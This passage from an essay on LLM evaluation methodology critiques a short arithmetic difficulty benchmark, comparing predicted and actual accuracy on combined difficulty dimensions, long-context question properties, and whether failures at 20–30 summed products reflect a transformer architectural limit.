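They also argue that D1 scores go up and down in the middle of the range, whereas a real cause of difficulty would produce a smooth decline. The reported percentages suggest about five items per level, and with so few, chance alone would make the curve uneven. The same rule would exclude two dimensions they keep. On D7, GPT-4o Mini recovered from failure to 100% and then failed again, and on D8 two models had isolated successes after they had begun to fail.

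D9 is a different case. Patil and colleagues treat the size of numbers as interacting with the operator. That is a reason to keep both settings, because neither one alone shows the interaction, but the short test drops both.

D4, the number of products to add, stays in the short test even though its reported scores don't separate these seven models at all. D4 needs more levels between 12 and 30 products, just as D3 needs harder operators.

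### What a short test can do without being complete

A five-part test can be useful without being complete. Programs write and mark all the items, so a developer can run it after every change to a model. If the model starts to solve every item, the developer can make the test harder by changing one number in the generator's settings. The test also shows differences that a total score hides, such as the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on repeated addition. If a new version of a model gets worse only at nested brackets, the developer knows where to start looking for the cause.

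Calling a profile "complete" does harm when someone takes a good profile as evidence that the model has no other weaknesses. The profile could support that conclusion only if it predicted the model's results on tests it doesn't include.

### Predicting items that are hard in several ways

One such test is whether the separate curves predict accuracy on items that combine dimensions. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) offers a baseline for the simplest case, two independent questions joined into one. An ideal reasoning model's accuracy on the joint question should equal the product of its accuracies on the parts. If a model solves 80% of certain bracket items and 70% of certain long sums, it should solve 56% of random pairs containing one of each. A much lower score would mean that combining the tasks adds a difficulty missing from the profile.

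Often both kinds of difficulty affect the same calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) reports scores that can be used to check this case. Its benchmark, GSM-AB, has 2,000 word problems in 20 configurations, with two to six operations and numbers of three to six digits. The generator first writes an expression with six-digit numbers, then replaces the numbers with shorter ones and keeps the operators and brackets. A language model turns each version into a story, so the wording can differ between versions.

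The table uses scores from two models that wrote out their reasoning, with 100 problems per configuration. The predictions use only the first three rows, the ones a one-at-a-time design would have measured.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 operations, 3 digits | 99% | 99% |
| 2 operations, 6 digits | 73% | 95% |
| 6 operations, 3 digits | 87% | 97% |
| Predicted for 6 operations and 6 digits, if losses in percentage points add | 61% | 93% |
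| The same, if the losses multiply | 64% | 93% |
| The same, if losses in log-odds add | 15% | 86% |
| Actual score for 6 operations and 6 digits | 21% | 76% |

All three rules overestimate DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy. The log-odds rule comes close for Qwen3.5-27B, but partly by luck. A score of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 94.6% to 99.8%, and across that range the prediction falls from 51% to 3%. A developer therefore couldn't have learned how Qwen3.5-27B does on the hard combination from two accurate curves starting from very easy items.

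### Predicting other tests and new models

A developer can also hide a model's score on one dimension and try to predict it from the others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* separates two versions of this problem. *Interpolation* means predicting results on new items in a task the model has already taken, such as more nested-bracket problems. *Extrapolation*, which a claim of completeness requires, means predicting results on a different task, such as solving equations after a test of nested brackets.

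A model's results on a few tasks or benchmarks can predict its full results well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks and finds that two numbers per model capture most of the variation, so a few benchmark results are enough to estimate much of a new model's scorecard. Maimon and colleagues used 12 of their 44 tasks to reconstruct the full results of 20 models, leaving each model out of the analysis in turn. Their average squared error was 0.095, or a typical error of about 0.3 standard deviations if they measured it on standardised scores.

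In *Beyond Scores* (2026), estimates of detailed abilities from one mathematics benchmark predicted which items 41 models would solve on another. The AUC averaged 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the pair of benchmarks. AUC is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it missed. The simple baselines had an AUC of 0.5, but so does any method that gives all of a model's items the same probability. A harder baseline to beat would use only which items most models miss, and ignore the individual model's abilities.

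These successes support a diagnostic profile less than they seem to, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at most others. In Zhu's data, a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in held-out scores on work tasks, and three factors explained only slightly more. Kearns warns that abilities estimated without accounting for model size often turn out to be proxies for it. To justify five separate scores, a developer should show that they predict new results better than the total does.

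The predictions also fail in the cases where a diagnosis would be most useful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that its method is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any model in the table. In the study by Maimon and colleagues, the one poor reconstruction was of bloomz-1b7, a model near the bottom of their size range. Unusual tests raise the same problem. Zhu points out that a set of benchmarks can't be used to judge a new one if nothing in the set measures a similar ability, so the new benchmark then needs an outside criterion. Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks with the other three still available, and says that withholding all four at once would be a sharper test, which has yet to be done.

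### Scope, dispersion and depth in existing tasks

Difficulty dimensions should also help explain failures on problems that no generator wrote. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested three dimensions on 6,550 questions from 17 existing sets. Each question comes with a real text of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, such as a financial report or a book. They measured:

- *scope*, the share of the text that contains the evidence for the answer
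- *dispersion*, the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence
- *depth*, the number of steps in the longest chain from the evidence to the answer

For example, the question "Which of these two films came out first?" has a depth of 2, because the solver can look up the two years independently and then compare them.

Four models answered each question three times. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression in log-odds that controlled for the model, the set and the length of the text. The table shows how the predicted score changes when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its set.

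| Property | All 17 sets | The 9 sets in which depth varies enough |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.7 points | −2.1 points |
| Scope | −2.1 points | −2.7 points |
| Dispersion | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Depth | −1.6 points | −3.0 points |

The effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. They also roughly add up on the log-odds scale. The 164 questions that were above their set's median on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average, and the additive regression predicted most of that gap. Length was an exception, lowering scores about 0.9 points more when the evidence was broad than when it was narrow, and the same was true for dispersed evidence. A larger scope lowered the scores of three models but raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 1.6 points.

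Qin and colleagues also checked how well each kind of information predicts scores on questions left out of the fit. They measured the improvement as a reduction in cross-entropy, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions.

| Information used | Reduction in the penalty |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.6% |
| Length, scope, dispersion and depth | 0.7% |
| Which of the 17 sets the question is from | 4.5% |
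| Set, model and length | 5.8% |
| Set, model, length, scope, dispersion and depth | 6.4% |

A question's source was about six times as useful for predicting its difficulty as its four measured properties combined. Most of the predictable variation in difficulty must therefore come from something these properties don't capture. Some of it may come from scoring, because the question sets use different methods, from exact matching to a language model's judgement.

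The study may also underestimate depth. Two language models reconstructed the steps for each question and agreed on the depth in only 66% of cases. Where a set didn't already mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if a model answered it correctly three times from the evidence alone. This filter probably removed many questions with hard reasoning. Qin and colleagues claim only that the three properties complement length. Their results support this, but don't suggest that four properties are enough to describe a long-context task.

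### Whether 20 to 30 products is an architectural limit

If a failure came from the transformer architecture itself, a benchmark could report it once for all transformers. Patil and colleagues claim that the architecture causes the failures on D4, where all seven models failed between 20 and 30 products. They conclude that neither more parameters nor more training data can help.

But the models shared more than their architecture. They were given the same prompt, scored by the same program and probably trained on much of the same text, and the study includes no model with a different architecture for comparison. The models could also write the products down and refer back to them, so a limit on what they can hold internally wouldn't explain why they failed.

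If the claim is right, newer transformers should fail at the same point. None of the studies below used D4's sums, but they show how much such limits can depend on the way a model works.

Liu and Ran also had models write short Lean programs, which a computer then ran. On problems with six operations and six-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 21% to 92%. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, separately on written reasoning, Python and Lean. As the number of operations rose from two to six, its accuracy with written reasoning fell from 69% to 11%, while with either programming language it stayed at 86% or above. A sum of 30 products should be easy for a model that can run code, since it only has to copy the expression.

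Tools don't remove every limit, though. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 87% accuracy in Lean at two operations to 44% at four, even though 96% of its programs still ran. The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the model had given it the wrong calculation.

**With written reasoning.** Writing can change the shape of an accuracy curve as well as its height. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) models how language models count things in long texts. Without written reasoning, it treats the count as an estimate whose random error grows in proportion to the true number N. If the error has a standard deviation of s when N is 1, rounding gives the right answer with probability

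2Φ(1 / (2Ns)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With written reasoning, it assumes N separate steps, each with a chance γ of failing, plus a general risk of failure α, which gives

(1 − α)(1 − γ)^N

With the invented values s = 0.02, γ = 0.002 and α = 0, the two formulas give:

| Things to count | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
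| 25 | 68% | 95% |
| 50 | 38% | 90% |
| 100 | 20% | 82% |

The middle column falls quickly after 10, although the error grows smoothly and the formula contains no fixed number of memory slots. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence of such slots. But neither curve matches D4, where accuracy had fallen to 0% by 30 products.

If the architecture limits how many results a model can hold, the limit should be clearest when the model has to answer at once, without written reasoning. Nanda (2026), in *nocot-bench*, tested 284 models this way on generated items and placed them on a single scale with a version of the Rasch model that allows for guessing. In one set of items, which comes close to D4, the model sees a list of calculations such as 69×33+21 and has to name the result that occurs most often (*The NCRI domains*). The lists can have up to 113 calculations, but the hardest levels that count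 towards a model's score have 36, 48 and 64.

Nanda gave these levels only to the 35 strongest models, and kept a level if at least two of them scored significantly above a 5% floor. All three levels passed, but this doesn't refute a limit of 20 to 30 results, because a model may not need to hold dozens of results at once to score that well. Each level has 20 items, so 4 right answers are enough. In the published example with 48 calculations, the right answer occurs six times and the runner-up five. A model that worked out one calculation at random and reported the result would be right 6 times in 48, or 12.5% of the time. If the other items are similar, it would get at least 4 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. The full answers of four models, including GPT-6 Astra, are public, so anyone can check whether they scored much higher than random picking would.

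The nested expressions in the same benchmark are stronger evidence of progress, because working out one part rarely gives the answer. At least two models passed the level with 26 operations without writing out any steps. The seven older models had mostly failed by about seven operations, even though they could write out their steps. However, some parts of these expressions don't affect the answer, such as the number multiplied by zero in the published example with 16 operations.

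Broader estimates are consistent with this. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured tasks by how long they take people, and found that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour, much longer than for earlier models. A reader of that estimate objects in a comment that Astra is far better at some kinds of task than at others, so a single time may not describe it. If so, predictions from a few tests are least reliable for models like Astra.

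A developer could test the claim about D4 by giving its sums to current models in three ways: answering at once, writing out the steps with plenty of space, and using a program. If models failed between 20 and 30 products only when answering at once, that would suggest a limit on what they can do internally, though training might be able to change it. If they also failed at that point while writing out correct products, the cause would have to be in how they copy or add them. A current transformer that reliably solved sums of 50 products by writing out its steps would refute the claim as Patil and colleagues state it, because the models in which they found the limit could also write out their steps.
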